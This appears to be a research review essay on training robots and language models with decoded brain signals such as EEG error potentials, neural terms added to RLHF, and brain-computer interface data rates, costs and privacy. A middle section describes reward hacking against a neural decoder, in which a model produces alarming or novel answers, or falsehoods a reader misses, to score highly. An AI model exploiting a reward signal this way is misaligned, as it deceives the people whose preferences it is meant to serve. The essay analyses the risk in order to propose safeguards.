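An *error-related potential* (ErrP) is the brain's brief electrical response to noticing a mistake, and EEG can detect it from the scalp. It is appealing as a reward signal because people produce it automatically while they watch, without having to stop and press a button.

Roboticists have tried using decoded brain signals as feedback for more than 15 years. Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez used EEG-based rewards in robot reinforcement learning in 2010. S. K. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) used error-related potentials (ErrPs) from people interacting with real robots, and Xu and colleagues (2020) guided reinforcement learning with EEG. Donoso cites all three as evidence that reward and error signals can guide a learning robot. Most of the ErrP work has involved navigation, simple movement or a choice among a few actions.

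Suzie Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), used a harder task. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. Earlier systems usually treated an ErrP as a yes-or-no signal. Kim's decoder instead outputs a probability of error, p, and the arm receives a reward of 1 − p on top of its ordinary rewards. An action with p = 0.55 therefore adds 0.45 and one with p = 0.95 adds 0.05, whereas a yes-or-no signal would have treated them the same.

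The brain data came from a public dataset of 12 people who watched a real robot that sometimes did something they didn't expect. Kim built a decoder for each person by training a small neural network on the recordings of the other 11. Accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most people and barely better than guessing for a few.

Kim compared three rewards. The *sparse* reward gave points only for delivering the can and deducted points for collisions. The hand-written *dense* reward also gave points for keeping the arm close to an ideal path. The third added the decoded EEG to the ordinary task rewards. Each arm trained for 150 attempts of 1,000 steps, and Kim repeated the training five times for each person and reward. The table gives the average share of test attempts in which the arm delivered the can.

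| Stage of training | Sparse | Decoded EEG | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle third | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| Final third | 0% | 39% | 54% |

Kim calls the EEG and dense results comparable even though they differ by 15 percentage points. Results varied so much between runs that the size of this gap is uncertain, but the improvement over the sparse reward is much clearer. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) had already published the same experiment with the same figures in July, in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

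### What stored recordings can teach an arm

None of the 12 people saw the simulated arm. A program replayed their old recordings as if they were reacting to it, and Kim does not explain how the program chose which recording to play after each movement. If it played an "error" recording whenever the arm did something wrong, it already had a rule for what counted as wrong, and the EEG only reproduced the rule's output with some mistakes added. If it played the recordings regardless of what the arm did, the reward contained no information about the arm's behaviour.

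Kim also suggests that the EEG-trained arm took less direct routes because it was following people's unspoken preferences, such as keeping well clear of obstacles. But the volunteers' recordings can't contain a preference about how close this arm should come to the cereal box, and the arm trained on the sparse reward took equally indirect routes.

The experiment is better evidence that learning can work with a noisy decoder. Suppose a decoder gives yes-or-no labels and is right 80% of the time. Good movements then receive an average reward of 0.8, and bad ones 0.2. If the decoder is right only 60% of the time, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The arm needs more training to learn from the smaller difference, but good movements still receive more reward because random mistakes average out over thousands of steps. This may be why even people with poor decoders produced useful rewards. Averaging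 doesn't remove mistakes that a decoder makes every time.

The experiment lacked two comparisons. Training the arm with shuffled recordings, like those Moussa and colleagues used as a control for brain-tuning, would have shown whether the content of the EEG mattered or whether any extra reward of this size would have helped the arm explore. Training it with feedback from a person pressing a button would have shown whether the EEG was worth decoding.

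### How much weight to give the decoder

In November 2025, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, varied the weight on the decoded signal in a similar simulated task, again using the stored recordings. Their reward was

reward = task reward + α·(0.5 − p)

so the arm gains something when the decoder thinks an error is unlikely, loses something when it thinks one is likely, and gets nothing when it can't tell.

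| α | Success | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no EEG) | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

Results varied widely between runs, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. But at a weight of 0.5, the arm did worse than with no brain data, even though it collided with things least often. Kim and colleagues think a high weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious.

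Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that an arm can avoid errors without achieving anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delivering the can earns 50 points, takes 200 steps and ends the attempt, and that p is 0.3 whenever the arm is doing nothing wrong. At α = 0.1, each error-free step earns 0.02 points, so delivering the can earns 54 points in total and hovering without error for 1,000 steps earns 20. At α = 0.5, each step earns 0.1 points, so delivery earns 70 and hovering earns 100. The arm then scores higher by never delivering the can, even though the decoder has made no mistakes.

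Suzie Kim's thesis tested weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and found that 0.7 worked best. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different reward formulas and lengths of training, but they suggest that a good weight for one task may be bad for another. Roboticists can find a good weight by counting delivered cans, but a developer who wants a chatbot to respect someone's values has no similar way to measure success.

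*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) points out that EEG responses are often fleeting and prone to artefacts, and so proposes fNIRS, which few people have tried in reinforcement learning.

### A language model trained on decoded reading

Harada and Oseki applied the method to language. They also used existing data, a collection of EEG and eye-tracking recordings called ZuCo. Twelve people had read about 400 sentences from film reviews, one at a time, and tried to judge whether each was positive, negative or neutral. The readers never compared two sentences or said which they preferred.

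The researchers created the preference data by pairing sentences and counting the positive one as preferred to the neutral or negative one, using sentiment labels that other people had assigned. These preferences therefore reflect how positive a sentence is more than what the reader likes. If a reader enjoyed a harsh review more than a bland compliment, that response would be counted as an error.

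Their decoder was a language model, Llama 3, which received the words of each sentence together with 840 numbers summarising the EEG recorded while the reader looked at each word. It learned to give the preferred sentence of each pair a higher score. On sentences it hadn't trained on, it picked the preferred one 82.9% of the time, compared with 79.3% using the words alone and 75.4% with random numbers in place of the EEG. The EEG therefore improved accuracy by 3.6 percentage points over the words alone, but Harada and Oseki did not test whether the readers' eye movements would have added as much.

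They then trained GPT-2-large, an old and fairly small language model, to write more positive film reviews. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour the preferred text in each pair without first building a reward model. To compare sources of feedback fairly, they labelled the same 506 pairs in three ways, using the EEG decoder, human sentiment ratings and the decoder that received only the words.

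A newer language model, GPT-4o, judged which reviews were more positive. The model trained on EEG labels beat the untrained one and did about as well as the models trained on the other labels, or slightly better. Harada and Oseki emphasise the match with human ratings, but a text-only decoder with no brain data also produced feedback of about the same quality. Sentiment is easy to decode from text alone because the words of a review usually reveal it. EEG would contribute more where two readers of the same sentence react differently, but these labels can't test that because they are the same for every reader.

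The task was also so narrow that the training had an odd effect. Given the opening of a scathing review that asks whether anyone needs "a 77-minute film", the trained model answered "Absolutely!" and turned to praise. This counts as a success in the experiment, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to finish the review as it began.

### Satisfaction with generated images

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded new data and used people's own verdicts as labels. Ten healthy volunteers each looked at 130 images that an AI system had made from written prompts, and pressed a button to mark each one "satisfied" or "unsatisfied". The best decoder told the two apart 80.7% of the time.

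That figure applies to clear-cut reactions. The volunteers judged every image twice, and the researchers dropped any image that a volunteer judged differently the second time. This gave the decoder cleaner examples, but people often have mixed feelings in ordinary use, and that is often when a developer most needs to know what they think.

The finished system uses live EEG recorded while a person looks at an image. If the decoder estimates a less than 50% chance that they are satisfied, a language model rewrites the prompt and the generator makes a new image. The decoder doesn't identify what is wrong, so the language model has to find the error by comparing the image with the request, such as when someone asks for seven ice cubes and three coins and gets the wrong number. The system doesn't train the generator or the language model on the decoded signal, so neither changes permanently.

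The share of images that satisfied the user rose for all seven image generators that Zhang and colleagues tested. It rose from 39% to 80% for Qwen-image-plus and from 58% to 95% for Seedream 4.0, though the average human rating of Seedream's images rose only from 4.13 to 4.23 out of 5.

The baseline was the first image, so these gains combine the effects of the decoder and the rewriting. For a rough estimate of the decoder's share, suppose every new Qwen image has the same 39% chance of satisfying the user, the rewriting does nothing, and the decoder is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 images, the decoder accepts 31 of the 39 good ones and 12 of the 61 bad ones. If the system generates images until the decoder accepts one, 31 of every 43 final images, or 72%, will satisfy the user. The reported figure is 80%, so on these assumptions the rewriting helped too.

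But rewriting the prompts might have achieved most of this without an EEG headset. Zhang and colleagues don't report a version that rewrites every prompt the same number of times regardless of the EEG, or one that uses an AI model to determine when the picture matches the request. Either would have been a tougher comparison than the first image.

The system is meant to help people who can't easily speak or type, such as those with the motor disease ALS. That is a good reason to decode a simple yes or no, which most users could give more reliably by pressing a button. But the decoder learned from the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before each button press. For someone who can't press a button, the system would need another way to find the moment of judgement.

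### Adding a valuation signal to RLHF

Donoso cites this study as possible early support for his own proposal, which he calls *reinforcement learning from human brain*. He would go further than Zhang and colleagues and train the model itself. Ordinary RLHF adjusts a model to increase the average of a reward minus a penalty, and he adds one term:

r(x, y) + α·B(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the user's request and y is the model's output. The reward model's score, r, comes from human ratings. B is a number derived from a valuation signal, perhaps from the ventral striatum or vmPFC, and α sets its weight. The last term penalizes departures from the original model. In that term, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to the output, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

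Suppose a woman asks about a mole on her arm and reads two answers. The careful answer gets a rating reward of 1.0 and a neural score of 0.2, and the dramatic one gets 0.8 and 0.9. Leaving out the penalty, the totals are 1.0 + 0.2α for the careful answer and 0.8 + 0.9α for the dramatic one. The dramatic answer has the higher total when 0.7α is more than 0.2, so when α is above about 0.29.

| α | Careful answer | Dramatic answer |
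|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.25 |

If the weight is above the threshold, the decoded signal overrides what she said. That might be right if she rated the answers in a hurry, or praised the careful one because she thought she should. It would be wrong if the signal reflected alarm, or a first reaction that she considered and rejected, like the manager's flash of prejudice towards a job applicant. The formula treats all these cases the same way, and even a perfectly measured signal might reflect wanting rather than liking.

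The threshold also depends on the units. If the neural scores were 2 and 9 instead of 0.2 and 0.9, the dramatic answer would win at any weight above 0.03. Donoso assumes that someone has put the signal on a suitable scale, but doesn't specify how. One option is to rescale the signals so that every annotator's varies by the same amount. An annotator whose signal barely moves would then count as much as one whose signal swings widely, whether the difference comes from how much they care or how well the headset fits.

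B can be measured or predicted. During training, the language model produces far more outputs than anyone could read in a scanner, so a second model would usually have to predict how a brain would respond to them. The language model would then learn from a prediction of a signal that is itself an uncertain guide to value. Ordinary reward models also have to predict how people would rate outputs that nobody has read, but Donoso's version has more sources of error.

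### What happens when a model optimises against the decoder

A decoder that performs well in tests can fail once a model trains against it. Suppose a decoder correctly identifies whether a reader is satisfied for 800 of 1,000 test answers. Ten of the answers are alarming ones that hold her attention without helping her, and the decoder labels all ten "satisfied" with high confidence. These errors hardly affect the test result, since correcting all ten would raise accuracy only from 80% to 81%. But training a model to maximize the decoder's score rewards alarming answers. If the model learns to give them every time, the decoder will be wrong about all of its answers.

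The fMRI studies of value suggest that a model could exploit a valuation signal by producing novel or alarming output. With an error signal, it could make false statements without penalty if the reader missed them, but might lose reward for true ones that surprised her. The people in the ErrP dataset were reacting to a robot's unexpected actions, and such actions aren't always mistakes. If an assistant correctly suggests that a man's chest pain comes from his stomach, he may react as if it had made an error.

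None of these experiments shows how serious the problem would be. The arm in Suzie Kim's experiment could not learn to provoke favourable reactions, because the people whose recordings it used weren't watching it. Harada and Oseki fixed their labels before training began, so their language model could not try new sentences on the decoder and learn which scored well. Zhang and colleagues used live brain signals, but their generator didn't learn from one image to the next. A chatbot trained for months on its users' decoded reactions would have all of these opportunities. The closest evidence is the fall in success at high values of α, though noise and caution may explain it better than exploitation does.

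### Ways to limit the damage

The most obvious precaution is to include other evidence in the reward. Donoso presents the neural signal as a complement to ratings, and the arm in the November experiment did best with a moderate weight. But ratings help only when they disagree with the decoder strongly enough to outweigh it. They give no protection against a misleading answer that the annotator rates highly and that also produces a favorable neural signal.

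The penalty for departing from the original model also helps. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give the careful answer and the dramatic one, and α is 0.5, so the dramatic answer scores 0.15 higher. At the optimum, the odds of giving the dramatic answer are exp(0.15/β) to 1, so the model gives it 54% of the time when β = 1 and 82% of the time when β = 0.1. A strict penalty limits how far the model can follow a misleading signal. It limits useful changes just as much, because it depends only on how far the model has moved.

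Donoso would also record several brain regions at once, so that developers could check whether a high value score came with signs of novelty, salience or effort. This should help if those signals are easier to separate than the fMRI studies of value suggest. He suggests training the reward model on both brain signals and ratings, which he hopes would make it more robust. To keep the model from fitting the quirks of a few brains or one type of scanner, he recommends recording many people, combining different kinds of equipment and adding realistic distortions to the data. These measures wouldn't remove a weakness that most people share, such as paying attention to alarming news.

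Two other uses he mentions may be safer than using brain signals as a direct reward. Signs of confidence could determine how much each rating counts, and signs of surprise could help choose which outputs people examine more closely. The model would then get no direct reward for triggering these signals. It might still be rewarded for answers that made annotators confidently wrong, but only if someone rated those answers highly.

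Developers could also change the weight during training. Kim's thesis suggests starting low, to let the robot explore, and increasing the weight later. The November results suggest lowering it instead, because high weights brought gains early and then a plateau or decline. Lowering the weight over time also makes more sense as a defence against exploitation, since by late in training there has been more time for the model to develop behaviour that exploits the decoder's weaknesses.

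Whatever the schedule, the developers would need to test the decoder again on the trained model's new answers. In the example of the alarming answers, the original test would still show 80% accuracy after the decoder had become useless. The new test would require people to read the new answers and say honestly what they think of them. If the model keeps changing, the developers would have to repeat the test, and each round would use some of the human effort that decoding was supposed to save.

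## How much the recordings add and what they cost

Hubinger asked how much meaningful data a BCI would add to 30 minutes at a keyboard, and Long left the question open. By volume, a BCI produces far more data than a keyboard. *LibriBrain100* (Mantegna, Jayalath and colleagues, 2026) recorded people listening to audiobooks with an MEG scanner that has 306 sensors and reads each one 1,000 times a second. In half an hour, the scanner produces about 550 million readings, which fill 2.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. Someone typing 40 words a minute for the same time produces 1,200 words, or about 7 kilobytes.

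The volume of data is a poor guide, though, because neighbouring sensors largely record the same signal and much of what they pick up is noise. A better unit is the *bit*, the amount of information that settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Mineault and colleagues cite estimates of about 10 bits a second for a wide range of human behaviour and 39 for speech, and they collected the best reported rates for BCIs up to 2024. The table multiplies some of these rates by 1,800 to give the number of bits in half an hour.

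| Channel | Bits per second | Bits in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | 70,000 |
| Typing and other behaviour | 10 | 18,000 |
| Implanted electrodes, decoding speech | 8.7–13.3 | 16,000–24,000 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 7.0 | 12,500 |
| EEG, spelling | 1.3 | 2,400 |
| fNIRS, telling three responses apart | 0.08 | 140 |

These figures come from very different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The fastest EEG result, 16.9 bits a second, isn't in the table because it came from people looking at flickering targets and reveals little except where they looked.

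A high bit rate can also reveal little about the person. Mineault and colleagues mention a thin sheet of electrodes that decoded visual stimuli at 45 bits a second, though it had not yet been used in humans when they wrote. The experimenters had chosen the stimuli themselves, so they learned nothing new from those bits.

### Speech and typing interfaces in 2026

Implants have improved since that survey. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by ALS who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. Its 256 electrodes record from the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, and a decoder turns the signals into text as he tries to speak. He averaged 56 words a minute and rated 92% of the decoded sentences as at least mostly correct. In tests where he was asked to say sentences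 shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right.

People talk at roughly 150 words a minute. If that rate carries 39 bits a second, his 56 words a minute carry about 15 bits a second. So for deliberate messages, half an hour with the best implant yields somewhat more information than half an hour of typing and much less than half an hour of talking.

Another implant decodes attempted finger movements. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, report typing at 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, after as few as 30 calibration sentences.

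Scanners outside the head do much worse. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) used MEG to record nine people for 10 hours each while they typed, and their decoder got 39% of the words wrong. EEG is weaker still. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) reports character error rates of 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG for an earlier version of the same system. The volunteers were pressing real keys, so a keyboard would have captured their sentences at almost no cost.

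Some of the reported progress came from the lengths of words rather than from brain activity. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) introduced a popular way of decoding words that people hear. It cuts a three-second window from the recording at the start of each word and gives a network all of a sentence's windows together. Since people say several words in three seconds, neighbouring windows share most of their readings. The network can line up the shared readings, calculate how long each word lasted, and predict "the" for a short one.

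Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, replaced the MEG data with artificial signals that contained no brain activity. Accuracy on 50 common words was 22.0%, compared with 22.3% for the real recordings. When they decoded each real window separately, which removes the timing shortcut, accuracy was 9.5%.

A decoder trained to detect approval could make the same mistake. If readers spend longer on sentences they dislike, it could learn their opinions from reading times, which developers can measure without a scanner. Developers who claim that brain data adds something should therefore test their decoder on fake brain data with the real timing.

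Decoding words separately became effective when Jayalath and Parker Jones combined several recordings of each word and used a language model to favour plausible sentences. With a vocabulary of 92 words, the error rate fell from 65.6% with one recording per word to 36.6% with five. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) likewise concludes that usable decoding from outside the head requires several recordings.

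Neither aid transfers easily to values. First reactions can't be repeated, and the equivalent of a language model for values would fill gaps with what people usually want, just as a language model fills them with what people usually say. That would hide unusual preferences, which are the ones a recording would be most useful for finding.

### What a noisy label is worth

Preference inference often needs only a judgement, such as whether a reader approves of a reply. If yes and no are equally likely, and a label is right with probability q whichever is true, the label carries

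1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q·log₂(q) − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

H(q) is the uncertainty left after seeing the label. It is 0 for a label that is always right and 1 for a coin toss. The table compares decoded labels with a keypress, assuming people press the key they mean to press 95% of the time. Two of the decoders have accuracies taken from experiments on generated images and on snacks, and the other two are hypothetical.

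| Label | Accuracy | Bits | Labels that equal one keypress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypress | 95% | 0.71 | 1 |
| EEG, satisfaction with an image | 80.7% | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| Hypothetical decoder | 70% | 0.12 | 6 |
| fMRI, choice between snacks | 61.3% | 0.04 | 19 |
| Hypothetical decoder | 60% | 0.03 | 25 |

Information falls much faster than accuracy. Going from 95% to 70% loses about a quarter of the accuracy but five-sixths of the information.

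The last column applies when each label answers a different question; settling a single question takes more readings. To be 95% sure of one answer by taking the majority of repeated readings, a developer needs about 15 readings at 70% accuracy and about 65 at 60%, even if the errors are independent. These readings can't all be one person's first reactions to the same reply, since each person has only one.

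The table leaves out one advantage of decoders. An annotator presses one key for a reply of ten sentences, but her brain responds to every sentence. If a decoder could label each of these brain responses separately with 70% accuracy, the ten labels would carry about 1.2 bits, more than the keypress does.

### When asking would have been enough

A brain recording is useful only if it gives information about what a person wants that their actions don't already give. If V is what the person wants, A their actions and B the recording, this added information is I(V; B | A). If a woman's rating shows for certain whether she likes a reply, the recording adds zero information, however clear it is.

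Ratings are rarely that good. Suppose hers are right 90% of the time, a decoder is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Her rating alone provides 0.53 bits, and adding the decoder brings the total to 0.57. The decoder never changes the best guess, because when the two disagree, her rating is still right 79% of the time. If she could be asked a second time, and that answer were equally accurate and independent of the first, it would add 0.21 bits, about five times what the decoder adds.

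Asking again would not help if she made the same mistake every time, perhaps because she praises every reply out of politeness. A recording might help in that case.

Mineault and colleagues think brain data is worth collecting if it costs less per bit than behavioural data, or if behaviour can't reveal the information. They rule out fMRI for large-scale use because it needs a special room, technicians and coolant for the magnets. Their remaining candidates are implanted electrodes, electrodes on the brain's surface, and functional ultrasound, which uses sound waves to track blood flow. The first two require surgery. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, found only 15 studies of electrodes implanted in the cortex for communication, covering 29 cases. All of the participants had severe paralysis, so unlike paid annotators, they had a medical reason to accept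 surgery.

Donoso is more optimistic because he counts only the cost of adding a headset to a rating session that developers are already paying for. Whether the headset is worth adding depends on how much information it provides. For example, an annotator who earns $30 an hour and makes 60 ratings in that time at 95% accuracy provides about 43 bits, at 70 cents a bit. An EEG headset that adds one 70% accurate label per reply, about something she didn't rate, provides another 7 bits. It is worth using only if it costs less than $5 an hour, including the time to fit and clean it, because above that price more ratings would be a cheaper source of information. If the decoder could label ten sentences in each reply, the headset would be worth up to $50 an hour. These prices are invented, and real ones are hard to find. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* noted that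 no comprehensive overview of costs existed.

The other condition, that behaviour can't reveal the information, is hard to satisfy in a way anyone could check. If no behaviour ever revealed a motive, experimenters would have nothing to calibrate the signal against. They could still calibrate it if people hide the motive in some settings but not in others. For example, they could calibrate a decoder on opinions that people give anonymously, then use it when the same people rate their employer's product. They would have to assume that the signal means the same thing in both settings.

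Developers can train a model by neural imitation without grounding. But they can then show only that the model predicts recordings or does better on some other test, not that it has learned the hidden motive.

### How much data there is

Neural imitation usually depends more on the amount of data, because the model has to learn a whole pattern of activity instead of one label. *LibriBrain100* contains 104 hours of MEG from 33 people, including about 80 hours from one person. According to Mantegna and colleagues, that is about eight times as much from a single person as in the next comparable MEG dataset. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) describes an earlier EEG study that recorded one person reading aloud for 175 hours.

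In that EEG study and in the MEG typing study, accuracy improved log-linearly with data, so each doubling added about the same amount. This suggests that more data would help, but the recording time needed rises quickly. If going from 10 to 20 hours added five percentage points, the next five would take another 20 hours and the five after that another 40. Gaining 20 points would take a total of 160 hours per person. Most of the MEG volunteers were listening to Sherlock Holmes stories, so reactions to moral questions might have to be recorded from scratch.

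Sharing data between people reduces the amount each person needs to record. Mantegna and colleagues had about 40 minutes of recordings from each of 32 people. Adding the 80-hour volunteer's data to the training improved word recognition for the 32 by about 15 percentage points. Cutting the training data for some of them to about 10 minutes made no significant difference.

Using one person's recordings to help model another is promising for preference inference, because two people's brains might register approval in similar ways even if they approve of different things. A decoder trained mostly on one person might then need only a short calibration session with the next. The benefit for imitation is less clear, because a model that fills gaps in one person's data with another person's responses may also attribute the second person's opinions to the first.

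### Differences between people and changes over time

Results vary widely from person to person. One of the two people with the typing implant reached 110 characters a minute, while the other, according to Nature Asia, reached 47. Meta reports that the decoder in the MEG typing study got 61% of words right on average and 78% for the best participant.

The differences can be much larger when measured in bits. By the formula above, each prediction from Smith and colleagues' snack decoder carried about 0.098 bits for the nine volunteers it could read and 0.004 for the other eight, nearly 30 times less. A preference-inference system that weights labels by their reliability would therefore learn almost entirely from the people whose brain signals are easiest to decode, and their values may not be typical.

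People also change as they use an interface. The faster typist went from 30–40 characters a minute to 110 with practice, using the same decoder design, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*. If annotators learned to control a value signal in this way, it would become a deliberate input, like pressing a button, and would no longer show their unguarded reactions. That may be less likely than the typing result suggests, because typing uses the motor cortex, which people are used to controlling deliberately.

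The recordings also drift. Card and colleagues' system recalibrated its speech decoder continuously in the background to compensate for slow changes in neural activity. *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS* explains that surface electrodes should drift less because each one records the combined activity of many neurons. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person who used six spoken commands with such a device for three months without recalibrating it.

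When a speech decoder drifts, the user sees the wrong words and can correct them. Drift in a value decoder is harder to notice. If a man's approval readings for blunt replies fall over a year, the signal from his electrodes may have changed, or he may have come to dislike bluntness. The recording can't show which, so a preference-inference system has to ask him. Imitation avoids misreading him because it doesn't interpret the readings, but its model learns the changes in his electrodes along with his responses.

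### Whether a BCI is only a faster keyboard

niplav's main reason for doubting that BCIs will help with alignment is that they offer only a constant speed-up. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI system feedback or inspect its workings, and a BCI would let them do the same things faster. If it makes people twice as fast at supervising AI systems, the advantage disappears once the systems become twice as fast. Even a tenfold speed-up would last for only a little over three doublings.

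The 2026 results are even less favourable for deliberate messages than niplav assumed, because a healthy person can talk faster than the best implant can decode.

The best reply is that a recording may contain reactions that the person would never have typed, so it could add new information as well as deliver the old kind faster. niplav's argument is also stronger for supervising AI systems than for learning values. The work of supervision grows as the systems produce more, but a person's values don't grow with that output, so a single improvement in learning them could have a lasting benefit, though not a permanent one, because more capable systems will raise questions that the person has never considered. After weighing the arguments, niplav remained sceptical but raised the estimated value of BCI research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5.

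### What the people recorded give up

If a recording reveals something a person would not have typed, they may have wanted to keep it private. The most obvious example is inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. Equipment outside the head reveals little of it so far. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* reports that, with a vocabulary of five words, decoders identified 30–40% of the words the participant read silently, compared with 20% for guessing. They did no better than chance on words the participant only said internally.

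Implants can reveal more. Donoso cites Kunz and colleagues (2025), who decoded sentences that people with implants said only in their heads. The team also detected some of the numbers that participants counted silently in a task that didn't ask them to say anything. One safeguard the team tested requires the user to think a specific phrase before the system starts decoding.

Card and colleagues gave their participant a "privacy mode" for when he did not want the system to record data. This protection works well for someone who knows what they are about to reveal, but it is less useful to an annotator whose flash of prejudice is recorded before she can stop the recording. It also conflicts with the reason for recording her, which is to capture reactions she doesn't choose to report.

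Donoso calls brain data an unfiltered product of thought and expects that training AI systems on it would require stronger consent procedures. He also argues that the data could become more useful over time, as researchers discover new signals in old recordings. Participants would therefore be agreeing to disclose things that nobody can yet list. For example, someone who joins a study of brain signals for approval in 2026 could learn ten years later that the recordings reveal an illness.

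In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive categories in their privacy laws, and Montana and Connecticut passed protections for it in 2025. Californians can tell a company to limit how it uses their sensitive data, while companies in Colorado need consent to process it. But Colorado counts neural data as sensitive only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. The state's privacy law also generally excludes people acting as employees, so it may do little to protect a paid annotator.

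Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Deleting a recording doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

Half an hour of MEG fills 2.2 gigabytes, while 60 yes-or-no labels fit in eight bytes. A developer using preference inference could keep only the labels and delete the recordings. Developers using neural imitation must keep the recordings until training ends, and they can't easily tell which parts are safe to discard because they don't know what the signals mean.

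In practice, the difference may be smaller. Building a decoder takes recordings, and developers will want to keep them to check for drift or apply a better decoder later. Labels can also be more harmful than raw data if they leak, because anyone can understand "disapproves of her manager", but extracting it from MEG readings takes a working decoder. And California counts inferences about someone's preferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile, so the law may still apply after the company deletes the recordings.

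Imitation still requires more of participants, because they have to trust developers with whatever their recordings turn out to contain. Inference requires less only if the developers actually delete the recordings. The 33 people in *LibriBrain100* agreed to share their recordings under pseudonyms, and anyone can now download them. That is a fairly small thing to ask of someone listening to Sherlock Holmes, but it would be much more to ask of someone reading arguments about abortion or judging their employer.
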